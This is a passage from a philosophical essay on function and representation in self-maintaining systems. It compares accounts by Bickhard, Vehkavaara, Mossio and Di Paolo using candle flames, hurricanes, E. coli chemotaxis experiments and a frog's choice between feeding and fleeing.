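But the soot has no effect on the flame. The flame would burn just the same if the ceiling stayed clean, but it would go out if it stopped producing heat. So an observer doesn't have to choose lasting from a list of interesting effects, because the process itself depends on that effect. Mossio and colleagues build their account on this dependence. They argue that a process in a self-maintaining system exists partly because of what it does. The system "must" behave in a certain way or it will cease to exist, and they conclude that the conditions of its existence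 are the norms of its activity.

A condition that something must meet to exist isn't necessarily a norm for it. A snowman must stay below freezing to survive, but nobody thinks this is a norm for snowmen. A flame differs because its own burning helps to maintain the conditions it needs. This loop gives a principled reason for judging the flame's activity by whether it helps the flame last, and it answers Bickhard's worry that functions might depend on an observer. It doesn't give the flame a reason to go on burning, or make it good that it does. If the norms of function are only descriptive, a principled reason for using this standard may be all the theory needs. This leaves open whether the theory also closes Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

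The physics of flames also suggests a rival standard. Rod Swenson, who works on the thermodynamics of living things, has proposed that physical systems take the available path that evens out differences in energy fastest. If evening out these differences as fast as possible were the flame's goal, a candle that burned down in an hour would do better than one that lasted all evening, and a flame that went out for lack of wax would have succeeded completely.

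Bickhard could reply that the flame would reach equilibrium without doing anything, so its activity can't be what gets it there. This is true of the flame but not of the wax, which can sit in a drawer for decades if nothing lights it. Lasting is therefore the obvious standard if the system is the flame, but less obvious if the system is the candle and the surrounding air. Bickhard acknowledges that a flame has no clear boundary. He can explain why flames last without one, but he still needs a reason, other than our interest in flames, to treat the flame as the thing that succeeds or fails.

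### Does a tornado have interests?

Vehkavaara accepts that candle flames and tornadoes have natural self-interests but denies that they try to serve those interests. A tornado's interest doesn't prompt it to act or to look for ways to survive. The tornado just happens to have a structure that keeps it going for a time. Only a system that can switch to an alternative when one way of surviving fails does more than that.

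A hurricane is a better example than a tornado. The thunderstorm above a tornado supplies most of the rising, rotating air, so the tornado has something in common with the pumped vat. A hurricane's winds evaporate water from a warm sea, the vapour condenses higher up and releases heat, and the heat drives the circulation that keeps the winds blowing. But a hurricane that stays in one place also stirs up cold water from below, which weakens it. By Vehkavaara's standard, the evaporation is functional for the hurricane and the stirring is dysfunctional. Both claims are easy to understand and probably true, but it still sounds wrong to say that the hurricane made a mistake or that things went badly for it.

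It is odd to say that a hurricane has an interest, but one can accept this as harmless if "interest" is a technical term, used as modestly as "controls" is when we say that a tap controls a hose. Vehkavaara needs interests of this kind to exist without representation, and a hurricane clearly has no representations.

But a norm that applies to hurricanes may add nothing to our account of them. Meteorologists can predict a hurricane's course from temperatures, pressures and winds, and their predictions wouldn't change if they added that it had an interest in lasting. Some theorists now require that goal-directed behaviour be distinguishable by measurement, at least in principle, from other behaviour. A flame or a hurricane would have trouble meeting that requirement. Vehkavaara himself requires that a system's success have real effects, whether or not anyone describes it as success. A hurricane's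 lasting has effects, but the fact that it counts as a success adds no others, because nothing in the hurricane responds to doing well or badly.

This is awkward for Bickhard too. He rejects the selection account because, he argues, a part's history makes no difference to what the part does now. Critics can likewise say that a flame's norm makes no difference to what the flame does. His position is stronger for systems that can switch between activities. When foraging stops working, a bear does something else, so the failure affects what the bear does next.

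### Closure and differentiation

Mossio and colleagues narrow the class of systems with functions, but flames meet their first requirement, organisational closure. This is a circular dependence between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale activity that produces it. They illustrate it with a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Above a certain temperature, the liquid forms cells in which billions of molecules turn together, each cell rotating in the opposite direction from its neighbours. The molecules make up the cells, and the cell a molecule belongs to determines which way it turns. A flame has closure because the chemical reactions produce the flame and the flame keeps the reactions going. Mossio and colleagues therefore agree with Vehkavaara that a flame is subject to a norm.

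They deny that the parts of a flame have functions. For its parts to have functions, a system must also have organisational differentiation, which means it produces distinct structures, in different places, that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A cell, for example, makes both a membrane, which keeps the right concentration of chemicals inside, and DNA, which serves as a template for proteins that decay and need constant replacement. They argue that in a flame, many kinds of molecule merely combine to produce a single pattern.

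A part then has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation, that organisation helps produce and maintain the part, and the system is differentiated. The heart meets all three conditions, since it keeps the body alive, the body keeps the heart alive, and the body has many other organs with different jobs. Oxygen meets the first and third but not the second, because the body doesn't produce it. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen, food and gravity useful rather than functional.

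Later versions of the theory use the idea of a closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up while the process lasts, as an artery channels blood. Constraints form a closed set when each depends on others in the set to produce or maintain it. Artery walls, for example, need oxygen from the blood that arteries carry.

The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that such theories are too liberal because they give functions to systems that plainly lack them. Other critics argue that a candle flame passes the test if one describes it in enough detail. An observation from Michael Faraday's lectures on the candle helps their case. The air that the flame draws upward cools the outside of the candle, so the rim stays solid while the middle melts, forming a cup that holds the liquid wax until the wick takes it up. The cup is a distinct structure, the flame's draught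 maintains it, and it helps keep the flame burning in a way that the draught alone does not.

Defenders can reply that the cup is part of the candle, not the flame. But a flame has no clear boundary, so the answer then depends on where one draws it. They can also reply that one cup is trivial beside the thousands of enzymes in a cell. That is true, but it makes differentiation a matter of degree. A theorist could accept that if the degrees are in the system itself and don't come from the investigator's choice of description. Without a rule for counting constraints, a function could again depend on an observer, which was the second circle Bickhard set out to avoid.

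### Alive, dead or in difficulty

Another group of theorists started from autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to define life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including its boundary. Barrett credits a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber with giving this idea a teleological reading, in which self-production is a source of purpose. Ezequiel Di Paolo then led the attempt to develop a theory of norms from it.

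In 2005 Di Paolo argued that self-maintenance alone couldn't supply enough norms. A system either maintains its organisation or has lost it, so by this standard it can only be alive or dead. This leaves out illness, stress and fatigue, in which an organism is alive but something is going wrong, and it leaves a living organism nothing to improve.

Suppose a cell has ten units of stored energy, spends two units an hour and dies when the store is empty. It drifts into a place where it can take in only one unit an hour. The store falls by one unit an hour, and after ten hours the cell dies. By the bare standard, the cell was a complete success for all ten hours.

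Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that move it toward the limit of what it can survive from those that move it away, and it acts to reverse the harmful changes before it reaches the limit. Suppose the cell can slow its metabolism when its energy store is low and falling. After six hours it has four units left, and it cuts its energy use to one unit an hour. The store stops falling, and the cell lives. Low energy is now a difficulty the cell deals with, as well as a stage on the way to death.

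Bare self-maintenance could be said to come in degrees already, since an observer can work out that the first cell has three hours left or that a candle has enough wax to last until midnight. But these degrees don't affect what the cell or the flame does. Di Paolo adds the requirement that the system be sensitive to them. His adaptivity closely resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, since both require a system to tell conditions apart and change what it does. The theories differ on where norms begin. Bickhard thinks a flame's processes already serve functions, and that the ability to switch between activities comes later. Di Paolo thinks nothing can be better or worse for a system from its own standpoint until the system regulates itself.

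Mossio and colleagues go beyond alive and dead in another way, by distinguishing contributions that a kind of organism can't do without from contributions to one particular way of living. People can't survive without blood circulation, but they can survive without sight. Someone who goes blind has to find other ways of getting food and moving around, so the eyes have failed relative to one way of living even though the person survives. In a related approach, Barandiaran and Rama connect an organism's particular goals to its overall self-maintenance through layers of means and ends, so a movement can fail as a means without threatening the organism's survival.

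Adaptivity doesn't remove the asymmetry Vehkavaara noticed, because it measures how well a system is doing by its distance and direction from a limit, and so still defines success as avoiding something. Barrett finds the same problem in the theories that followed Di Paolo's. The norms they explicitly define only rule things out, yet they also use adaptivity to explain how an organism's life becomes richer. A limit can explain why a starving animal should look for food, but not why a well-fed one would be better off exploring than sleeping, unless exploring eventually affects its survival.

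Di Paolo's remedy could also make the account circular again. If a norm exists only where a system distinguishes good trends from bad ones, and if distinguishing them means representing them, then norms depend on representation. The example of the cell with the falling store doesn't force that conclusion. A low level of some molecule could trigger the slower metabolism directly, much as a warm strip opens a thermostat's contact, without any state of the cell standing for danger or survival. The cell differs from the thermostat in that its continued existence depends on what its switch does.

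## Does a bacterium represent its food, its goal, or neither?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward certain sugars and amino acids. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis, and they call a chemical that draws the cell an attractant. Bickhard and Vehkavaara both use this swimming as their example of a living thing that switches between activities. It is a better test than the imaginary cell with the falling energy store because biologists have identified most of the proteins involved. If something in the cell stands for its food or its survival, we should be able to identify it.

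### From receptor to motor

The cell swims by turning several long helical filaments, called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. According to Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim*, a flow of ions, usually protons, into the cell drives such motors. When they turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, which biologists call a run. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot until it faces a roughly random direction. The cell can't steer toward anything and can only change how soon it tumbles.

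Four steps connect an attractant to the motors.

1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptor proteins in the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor. One, called Tar, binds the amino acid aspartate, and another, Tsr, binds serine.
2. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. Binding an attractant makes CheA less active.
3. Active CheA supplies phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing them, so the amount of phosphorylated CheY closely follows CheA's activity.
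4. Phosphorylated CheY drifts to the motors and makes clockwise turning more likely.

More attractant therefore means less phosphorylated CheY and a longer run. But these steps alone would keep the cell running wherever attractant was plentiful, even when it was swimming away from the highest concentration. The cell also needs to register whether the concentration is rising.

It does this through a slower process, methylation. One enzyme adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. The more tags a receptor carries, the more it activates CheA. When an attractant binds and CheA becomes less active, the enzyme that removes tags slows down too. Tags then build up over seconds or minutes until CheA is about as active as before, even though the attractant is still there.

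Attractant binding follows the present concentration, while the tags reflect the recent past. If a cell swims from weak sugar into stronger sugar, binding rises at once but the tags haven't caught up, so the run continues. If it then stays in the strong sugar, the tags catch up and the cell goes back to tumbling at its old rate.

Nothing in this machinery specifies a concentration for the cell to reach. The closest equivalent to a thermostat's set point is the activity level CheA returns to, but that level is about the same in weak and strong sugar, so it can't represent an amount of food. Some theorists interpret this adaptation as an internal model of the signal, which is a separate argument. Chemotaxis may not even have a control goal in Bickhard's sense, because the cell keeps alternating between runs and tumbles at any concentration, and no condition ends the loop.

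### Following single cells

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published the first detailed tracks of swimming *E. coli*, some of which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*. They built a microscope that automatically followed one cell in three dimensions and recorded its position about 12.6 times a second. In a solution with no gradient, one normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres a second, and its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. Across the normal cells they tracked, runs averaged about 0.9 seconds and tumbles about 0.14 seconds.

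In a uniform solution, a given cell's chance of ending a run in the next instant was constant, however long the run had lasted. A mutant that could not perform chemotaxis made a single run throughout its 7.2-second track.

In gradients of serine and aspartate, the cells tumbled less often when swimming up the gradient than in a uniform solution, and about as often when swimming down it. So the cells drift toward the attractant because their runs up the gradient last longer. They have no special response to swimming down it, at least in gentle gradients like these.

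In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1972), Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland had meanwhile asked how something as small as a bacterium could detect a gradient. They calculated that in a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentration at the two ends of a cell differs by only one part in ten thousand. At a concentration where chemotaxis still works, a small volume near one end would hold about 60 molecules of attractant. Random movement alone would change that number by about eight, far more than the difference between the two ends.

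A cell could avoid this problem by comparing concentrations at different times as it swims. One experiment tested this by mixing *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a new solution within about a fifth of a second. The concentration was the same everywhere by the time the bacteria were observed, so a cell that compared the concentrations at its front and back should have swum normally.

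When serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam in unusually smooth lines. After some increases, they took up to five minutes to return to normal. When serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly and recovered in about twelve seconds. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone identified all 15 test cases correctly.

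Macnab and Koshland concluded that the bacteria have a rudimentary "memory", meaning that they retain and use information about past events. They left open whether the resemblance to a nervous system was more than formal. The methyl tags now explain most of what they saw. But a lag alone does not represent the past, since a stone wall that is still warm after sunset also carries information about the afternoon. The tags differ from the wall's warmth because the cell uses them in a comparison that helps it find food.

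### Adler's starving mutants

A bacterium needs food but might detect something else. Before 1969, many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a chemical. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* could respond to the chemical itself.

He filled a thin glass tube with a solution of a possible attractant and put it into a suspension of bacteria for an hour. He then washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. Bacteria began to gather in the tube at a glucose concentration of about 0.4 micromolar.

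Adler then showed that attraction and nourishment can each occur without the other. *E. coli* grew on glycerol but did not swim toward it. It swam strongly toward serine but not toward pyruvate, the first product it makes from serine, although it used pyruvate readily. Two mutant strains that lacked working versions of three enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose still swam toward it. One strain had a damaged copy of each enzyme's gene, and the other had no copies. Bacteria also swam toward chemicals that they can hardly use but that resemble their usual attractants, such as D-fucose, which resembles galactose. Other mutants could use an attractant normally but no longer swam toward it.

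The cell is therefore following a proxy, which is usually a good one. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Adler (2025) describes a 1966 experiment in which bacteria at the centre of a soft gel ate the attractants around them, creating gradients that they then followed outward. But in a tube of D-fucose, the same machinery takes the cell to a place with nothing to eat.

Whether such a cell falsely represents D-fucose as food depends on what the state that prolongs its run represents. The same question arises for the galactose mutant, which has working receptors and swims toward real galactose, though galactose is not food for it. If the mutant's state represents galactose, it is correct. If it represents food, it is wrong. If it represents only that binding to the receptors has increased, it is correct, and so is the corresponding state of the cell in D-fucose. Adler's results are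 compatible with all three readings, since the cell swims the same way on each.

### When metabolism does the steering

Adler's conclusion became so well established that simulations of chemotaxis left out metabolism. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) instead simulated chemotaxis with metabolism and no receptors.

Each of their simulated cells contained a catalyst that used raw material and a source of energy to make more of itself. The catalyst also decayed, so its level fell unless the cell found more of both resources. The more catalyst a cell had, the more likely it was to tumble, so a well-fed cell tumbled nearly all the time and stayed where it was, while a hungry one wandered at random. This behavior differs from the gradient climbing that Berg and Brown observed, but it also gathered the cells around food.

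Egbert and colleagues placed 100 cells at a time in a square world and varied what it contained. When they spread a second kind of food everywhere, the cells stopped gathering around the first. When they added a chemical that made one food unusable, the cells left that food but continued to gather around another. The cells also moved away from a poison, though they had no sensor for it. One food attracted only cells that had already picked up an ingredient they needed to use it. Where two resources and a poison overlapped, the cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism work, even though neither resource was most concentrated there.

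These cells would be harder to fool than Adler's, because a chemical like D-fucose wouldn't raise the level of the catalyst and so couldn't hold them. They could still go wrong, for instance if a chemical boosted the catalyst at first and destroyed it later. The catalyst is part of what the cell has to maintain, which makes it an odd candidate for a representation of how well the cell is doing. It is more like the heat of a flame than a reading on a thermometer. The cell also has no state that represents the level of catalyst it ought to have.

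The simulation shows only that metabolism could steer a cell. Egbert and colleagues call it a proof of concept, chose its constants partly to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and let their simulated cells move without using energy. But they also review evidence from real bacteria. Later experimenters found *E. coli* moving toward glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had found no attraction. *E. coli*'s movement toward oxygen depends on using the oxygen. Another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but that it can't use, and blocking its use of one attractant ends its attraction to that one alone. Biologists use the term "energy taxis" for movement that depends on the cell's energy production.

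In most of these cases, metabolism probably acts through the usual signalling chain, but there may also be a more direct route. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts on the motor's switch and makes clockwise turning more likely, as the catalyst does in the simulation. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, no one had tested whether fumarate guides real cells this way.

So *E. coli* seems to respond both to proxies for food and to some of food's effects on itself, which may be better than responding to either alone. In further simulations, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found situations where a simple version of each kind of control failed to prolong a cell's life, and showed that a simple switch could combine the two. Energy taxis matters to the question of representation because it gives the cell a second source of guidance, which can conflict with the signals from its receptors.

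### How much information does the cell use?

Mattingly and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how quickly cells acquire information about the signal and how fast they climb a gradient, and calculated the greatest speed that much information would allow. A typical cell in a gradient about a centimetre long gets around 0.01 bits a second. A report of a fair coin toss provides one bit if it is always right, and about 0.01 bits if it is right 56 times out of 100. Yet the cells climbed at close to the greatest speed that so little information allows.

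*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), by the same group, measured the activity of CheA in single cells and found that a typical cell gets orders of magnitude less information than the random arrival of molecules would allow. The main limit is therefore inside the cell, although many biologists had assumed since Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 analysis that it was the random arrival itself. Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, adds that performance also depends on the cell's movement strategy, so it can't be determined from information and noise alone.

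Given these measurements, any representation in the cell is very unreliable. If its internal state means that conditions are improving, then in a shallow gradient that state must often be wrong. An unreliable signal can still be worth following, as a smoke alarm is even if burnt toast usually sets it off, so unreliability doesn't rule out representation. The number of bits doesn't establish representation either, because it measures only how closely behaviour or chemistry depends on a signal. A gradient of a useless attractant could supply as many bits as a gradient of sugar.

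### Vehkavaara's diagram

In Vehkavaara's account of the thermostat, each state of the sensor indicates an action, and he extends this account to the bacterium. He uses "differentiator" for the part that sorts environments into types, and "final states" for the states that part can end up in.

| Part of the diagram | Thermostat | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiator | Temperature sensor | Set of receptors |
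| Types of environment | Below or above the set temperature | Nutrient rising or falling |
| Final states | Heating on or off | Receptors relatively full or relatively empty |
| Activities | The same as the final states | Run or tumble |

A final state is a representation only if it both sorts environments into types and indicates something for the system to do. In the thermostat, the indication and the action are the same event, while in the bacterium a chain of proteins connects them.

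The biology needs two corrections. First, a cell that has been in strong sugar for a while tumbles normally, so full receptors don't keep it running. The level of phosphorylated CheY would be a better choice for the final state, because it reflects the difference between present and recent binding. Second, this level varies continuously and only changes the probability of a tumble, so there aren't really two final states. Neither correction affects the main argument, because the diagram is a formal model and Vehkavaara says one has to identify its parts separately in each real system.

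Vehkavaara claims that a cell this simple would represent a type of environment but no object. A biologist can distinguish serine from sugar and sugar from the water around it, but the cell's signalling chain combines everything that binds into one effect on the motors, so nothing at the motors stands for a molecule of sugar or a patch of food. In his view, a system has objects of its own only if it can pick out patterns that stay constant as its picture of the situation changes. He doubts that chemotaxis needs this, but leaves the question open until more of the biochemistry is known.

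The diagram also has no part that stands for the goal. This fits the machinery, in which nothing appears to represent survival. But Vehkavaara's standard of success, "life or death is the criterion", is very coarse for a run that lasts one second. In 1967 John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl described 40 *E. coli* mutants that could swim but not perform chemotaxis. The one they studied in detail grew at a normal rate under several conditions. In a rich broth, a cell can swim at random all its life without dying of it. Judging a single run requires a finer standard, such as whether running contributed to the cell's nourishment. Vehkavaara's account of function can supply this standard, but then life or death explains only why nourishment matters.

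Error raises a further difficulty. Vehkavaara labels one type of environment "increasing concentration of nutrient molecules". But he takes from Bickhard the idea that a final state classifies together all the environments that would produce it. On that definition, rising D-fucose belongs to the same type as rising galactose, so the classification can't be mistaken, though the indication that the bacterium should run can be. An account of the bacterium's errors therefore has to rest on what its states indicate, not on how they classify environments.

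### Saccharin and the starvation signal

Vehkavaara also suggests how a bacterium might detect such an error. Suppose that saccharin blocks the receptors, so the cell keeps swimming straight as if glucose were increasing and begins to starve. The enzyme that normally starts to break down glucose has none to work on, so it converts ATP, the cell's energy carrier, into a related molecule called cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP takes ATP's place on the cell's proteins, which slows energy use and gives the cell time to correct its course. Later in evolution, cyclic AMP became an alarm signal that turns on the enzymes for using other sugars. Vehkavaara develops this account from work by Gordon Tomkins and Jesper Hoffmeyer, and calls it "somewhat speculative".

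The last part is close to the truth. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose, its cyclic AMP level rises, and cyclic AMP and a protein called CRP together turn on genes for using other sugars. But a separate enzyme, adenylate cyclase, makes the cyclic AMP. The system that brings glucose into the cell makes this enzyme more active when little glucose is coming in. Cyclic AMP is also far too scarce to displace much ATP.

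The proposed correction would not work as described either. The motors run on protons, so saving ATP wouldn't directly stop them. But the cell needs ATP to phosphorylate CheY, so a serious shortage would make it tumble less and swim straight for longer. Cyclic AMP also promotes flagella production, which suggests that a hungry cell prepares to travel. And methylation would usually end the false signal without any alarm, because cells adapt to a steady attractant whether or not it feeds them.

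Vehkavaara anticipates this objection and answers that even if the history is wrong, it shows that this kind of switch needs only minimal representation. That is a fair claim about what is possible. But the actual starvation signal registers a lack of glucose, and it would rise just the same in a cell whose receptors had guided it perfectly through an empty medium. The signal helps the cell cope with failure, but it doesn't register that its receptors had guided it wrongly. Energy taxis is a more promising example, because falling energy could change the cell's swimming while its receptors were still directing it towards a useless attractant. Even then, to count as detecting an error, the cell would have to do more with the conflict than add up two influences on its motors.

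### No representation, or signs everywhere?

In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Jerry Fodor argued that simple organisms don't need mental representations. He distinguished properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light, from properties that don't, such as being a crumpled shirt. A sensor can respond to light because light has regular physical effects on it. No such sensor can exist for crumpled shirts, so a creature that picks them out must represent them as crumpled shirts, presumably by inference from what it senses. Paramecia, which are single-celled organisms larger than bacteria, respond only to properties that figure in laws.

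Adler's results fit Fodor's argument well. The receptors respond to molecules of a certain shape. They can't respond to whether a molecule is food, since the same sugar feeds one strain and not another. But Fodor's conclusion is about whether we need to suppose mental representations to explain behaviour. Vehkavaara could accept it and still call the level of CheY a representation in his minimal sense, though he would need to explain why the word is worth using.

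Tyler Burge gives a more detailed alternative in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He allows that very simple organisms act, as when a paramecium swims or an amoeba eats, and calls this primitive agency. It involves the whole organism but no representation of a goal. He also allows that organisms register information, in that some of their states have the function of varying with conditions around them. On his account, perception begins only with constancies, such as the capacity to see a plate as round from different angles, which separate how things are from how they stimulate the senses. Where registration explains everything an organism does, Burge sees no reason to add representation.

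Bacterial adaptation looks a little like perceptual constancy, because the cell responds in similar ways to similar proportional changes in weak and strong solutions. Burge could answer that the cell still responds only to changes at its own surface, and nothing in it distinguishes those changes from a property of the water outside. His answer seems right on the evidence so far.

Burge's other, more fundamental objection is that practical success and accuracy are different things. An animal that flees from harmless shadows may live longer because of its mistakes, and a correct perception may do an animal no good. If so, a run's failure to feed the cell doesn't show that any state of the cell was false. Vehkavaara would reply that he means a different kind of representation. He distinguishes representations that explain how things are, those that communicate, and those that guide behaviour,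 and he starts with guidance because most living things neither explain anything nor need to communicate. Part of the dispute is therefore about which concept of representation to use. But a representation that guides behaviour must still present the world as being some way, or it would only be a cause of behaviour, so Vehkavaara can't avoid the question of accuracy.

By Burge's standards, many biosemioticians err in the other direction. Vehkavaara quotes Hoffmeyer's view that the sign, not the molecule, is the basic unit for studying life, and the slogan that signs and life are coextensive. On this reading, aspartate is a sign of food for the bacterium, which interprets the sign by running. The loose connection between attraction and nourishment gives this reading some support. Chemistry doesn't require a cell to approach aspartate, any more than it requires a driver to stop at a red light.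 Peirce also thought that a microscopist who found purpose in a tiny creature's movements had found mind there, though he didn't mean that the creature was conscious.

But a sign in Peirce's full sense has an object, and here Vehkavaara disagrees with his colleagues. In Peirce's scheme, an interpretation tends to succeed because the object has already shaped the habit of interpreting. Vehkavaara argues that some useful habits arose by accident or for another purpose, so the object had no part in forming them. He therefore keeps the sign and the response and leaves out the object. This avoids crediting the bacterium with an idea of sugar. It also leaves less to distinguish a sign from a trigger, so he has to use the bacterium's interest in staying alive to help distinguish them.

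### Thermostat, flame and bacterium

The evidence is fairly clear that nothing in the cell stands for the bacterium's goal, whether that goal is a level of food or survival. Whether the bacterium represents food is less settled, because energy taxis ties the cell's movement to some of the effects of being fed, but the known machinery doesn't single out food as an object. The best remaining candidate for a representation is a state that indicates, unreliably, that conditions are improving and that the cell should keep going. Fodor and Burge would deny that this state is a representation, and would presumably put "no" in every row of the last column below.

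The table follows Vehkavaara's criteria. He leaves open whether having an interest of its own and minimal representation is enough to make a system alive.

| System | Interest of its own? | Switches between activities? | Minimal representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, people assign its goal | Yes, heating on or off, but not to maintain itself | Yes, of two types of environment |
| Candle flame | Yes, in continuing to burn | No | No |
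| *E. coli* | Yes, in maintaining itself | Yes, between running and tumbling | Yes, of a type of environment, but not of its goal and probably not of an object |

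## How is representation then explained in terms of function?

In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard uses the example of a frog to explain how representation could arise from processes that represent nothing. The frog may see a fly within reach of its tongue and, at the same moment, the shadow of a hawk. It can flick its tongue and eat, or it can dive into the water, but it can't do both. *E. coli* never has to weigh one course of action against another, because its level of phosphorylated CheY only changes how soon it tumbles.

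Before the frog flicks its tongue or dives, something in it has to indicate that both are possible. If the sight of a fly simply set off the tongue, the frog could not dive instead. The frog also has to choose between these interactions, and Bickhard thinks the choice should generally depend on how each is likely to end, so it needs indications of their outcomes too. Both kinds of indication sound like representations, since people who choose between two plans usually have ideas of both. Bickhard says that if either kind had to be a representation, his account would be "doomed to circularity".

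### Pointing without describing

Suppose one subsystem of the frog, F, controls flicking and another, D, controls diving. To indicate that flicking is possible, the frog needs only a pointer to F, not a description of flicking. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that leads the machine to another part of itself. Bickhard imagines a set of pointers in one privileged place, with the frog always choosing among the subsystems they lead to. He says other mechanisms would also work, since he needs only one that involves no representation.

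A pointer in Bickhard's sense needs only the kind of connection that a doorbell button has to its bell. The button rings a particular bell because of where the wire goes, and it doesn't describe the bell. So although programmers say that a pointer "refers" to something, a pointer in this sense doesn't have to represent what it points to.

Outcomes are harder, because the outcome of a flick hasn't happened when the frog has to choose. Bickhard admits that if the outcome were an event in the outside world, the frog would have to represent it, so he uses the frog's internal states as outcomes instead. Suppose swallowing something puts the frog's control system into a state E, and being under water puts it into a state W. The machinery for E exists even when the frog isn't in E, just as a warning lamp is there when it is off. So a pointer can lead to E too, and the frog can have a link from F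 to E and another from D to W. In a hungry frog the link to E might carry more weight, and a hawk's shadow might give the link to W priority over everything else.

After a flick, the frog either enters E or doesn't. Bickhard calls this a functional fact about the system, meaning it can affect what the frog does next without anything having to interpret it. If E doesn't follow within a second, for example, another circuit could turn the frog toward a different part of the pond. This extends the switch he used to define control goals, where the condition that ended the loop was also internal.

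Some part of the frog must still respond differently when a fly is near, but Bickhard denies that this response represents the fly. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, he calls such responses "contact" with the environment and distinguishes them from "content", which he finds only in the indications that they set up. He concludes that the frog represents "potentialities for tongue-flicking-and-eating, not flies".

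### Unstated truth conditions

Whether F leads to E depends on the surroundings. A flick will end in E only if something within reach is loose enough to pull in and small enough to swallow. Bickhard calls these conditions presuppositions of the indication and says that they are its truth conditions. On his account, the indication can therefore be true or false even though the frog contains no description of the world.

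He borrows the idea of implicit definition from mathematics. In David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, points and lines are whatever satisfies the axioms, with no separate definition of either. Similarly, the link from F to E picks out whatever surroundings would make a flick end in E, without describing them.

So far this describes what the frog's control system will do, not what is good for the frog. Bickhard brings in function by saying that an interaction's presuppositions are the conditions that make it appropriate, meaning likely to help the system maintain itself. The norm for representations is then a special case of the norm for functions, since an indication's function is to guide the frog to actions that help it maintain itself.

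These two accounts of the truth conditions usually agree, because swallowing usually feeds a frog. Philosophers often use the example of a frog that snaps up a lead pellet someone has rolled past it. If E is the state that follows swallowing, the accounts disagree about the pellet.

| What the frog flicks at | Does the flick end in E? | Does it help maintain the frog? |
|---|---|---|
| A fly within reach | Yes | Yes |
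| A moving spot on a screen | No | No |
| A lead pellet | Yes | No |

The frog makes no mistake about the pellet if the indication is true whenever the flick would end in E, but it is wrong if the indication is true only when flicking would help maintain the frog. Bickhard could choose a later outcome, such as the state that follows digestion, and then both accounts would count the pellet as a mistake. But any internal state can come about in the wrong way, just as a match can open a thermostat's contact in a freezing room. A nourishing but infected meal would raise the same problem.

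### Error that the frog can register

Bickhard requires system-detectable error, meaning that the system must be able to register and use its errors, not just make them. When the frog flicks at the spot on the screen, it fails to enter E, and this failure can change what it does next even if the frog doesn't think that it was wrong.

One reason for the requirement is that an animal can't learn from its mistakes unless they make some difference to it. Bickhard thinks it's clear that animals detect and use their errors, so he rejects any theory of representation that can't explain how.

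Bickhard's other reason is that a state can be right for a system only if it can also be wrong for that system. A map with a missing road misleads the people who use it, but the error makes no difference to the map. If the same is true of a system's states, they represent the world only for an observer, and we still have to explain how the observer represents it.

He also thinks this answers an old sceptical argument. To check a belief against the world, we seem to need another belief about the world, so we only ever check beliefs against beliefs. The frog does have a test that isn't another representation, since it flicks and E either follows or doesn't. But this doesn't defeat the sceptic, because E also follows when the frog flicks at the pellet.

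Bickhard then accuses the main rival theories of explaining error only from the outside. He has three philosophers in mind:

- Jerry Fodor took up the problem that Joan's fox raises for the crude causal theory, using a horse that someone mistakes for a cow on a dark night. He answered that horses would not cause "cow" thoughts unless cows did, while cows would cause them even if horses never did. The thought therefore means "cow". He called this relation asymmetric dependence.
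- Fred Dretske held, in his later work, that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Learning can give it that function, when the state comes to control an animal's movements because of what it indicates.
- Ruth Millikan also explained content by functions, but she traced the basic ones to natural selection.

Bickhard says that, on each theory, the animal has no access to the facts that make a state wrong. A frog can't work out whether the power of pellets to set off its tongue depends on the power of flies to do so. It also can't find out what its ancestors ate and compare that with what is in front of it. Only an observer who can already recognise flies and pellets could make the comparison.

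### Does an error have to be detectable?

An obvious reply is that Bickhard has confused what makes a state wrong with how anyone could find out. A woman who believes her great-grandfather was born in Leeds is mistaken if he was born in York, even if fire has destroyed every record. Fodor can likewise say that the dependence of horse-caused representations on cow-caused ones holds whether or not anybody can assess it. On Bickhard's theory, the frog can't assess its presuppositions either, since it registers only that E didn't follow.

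Bickhard could reply that he only requires error to be "at least potentially detectable". But to cover the great-grandfather, "potentially" has to include what the woman would have found if she had looked before the fire. If it includes that, a frog can potentially detect Millikan's kind of error too, for instance by falling ill after eating pellets.

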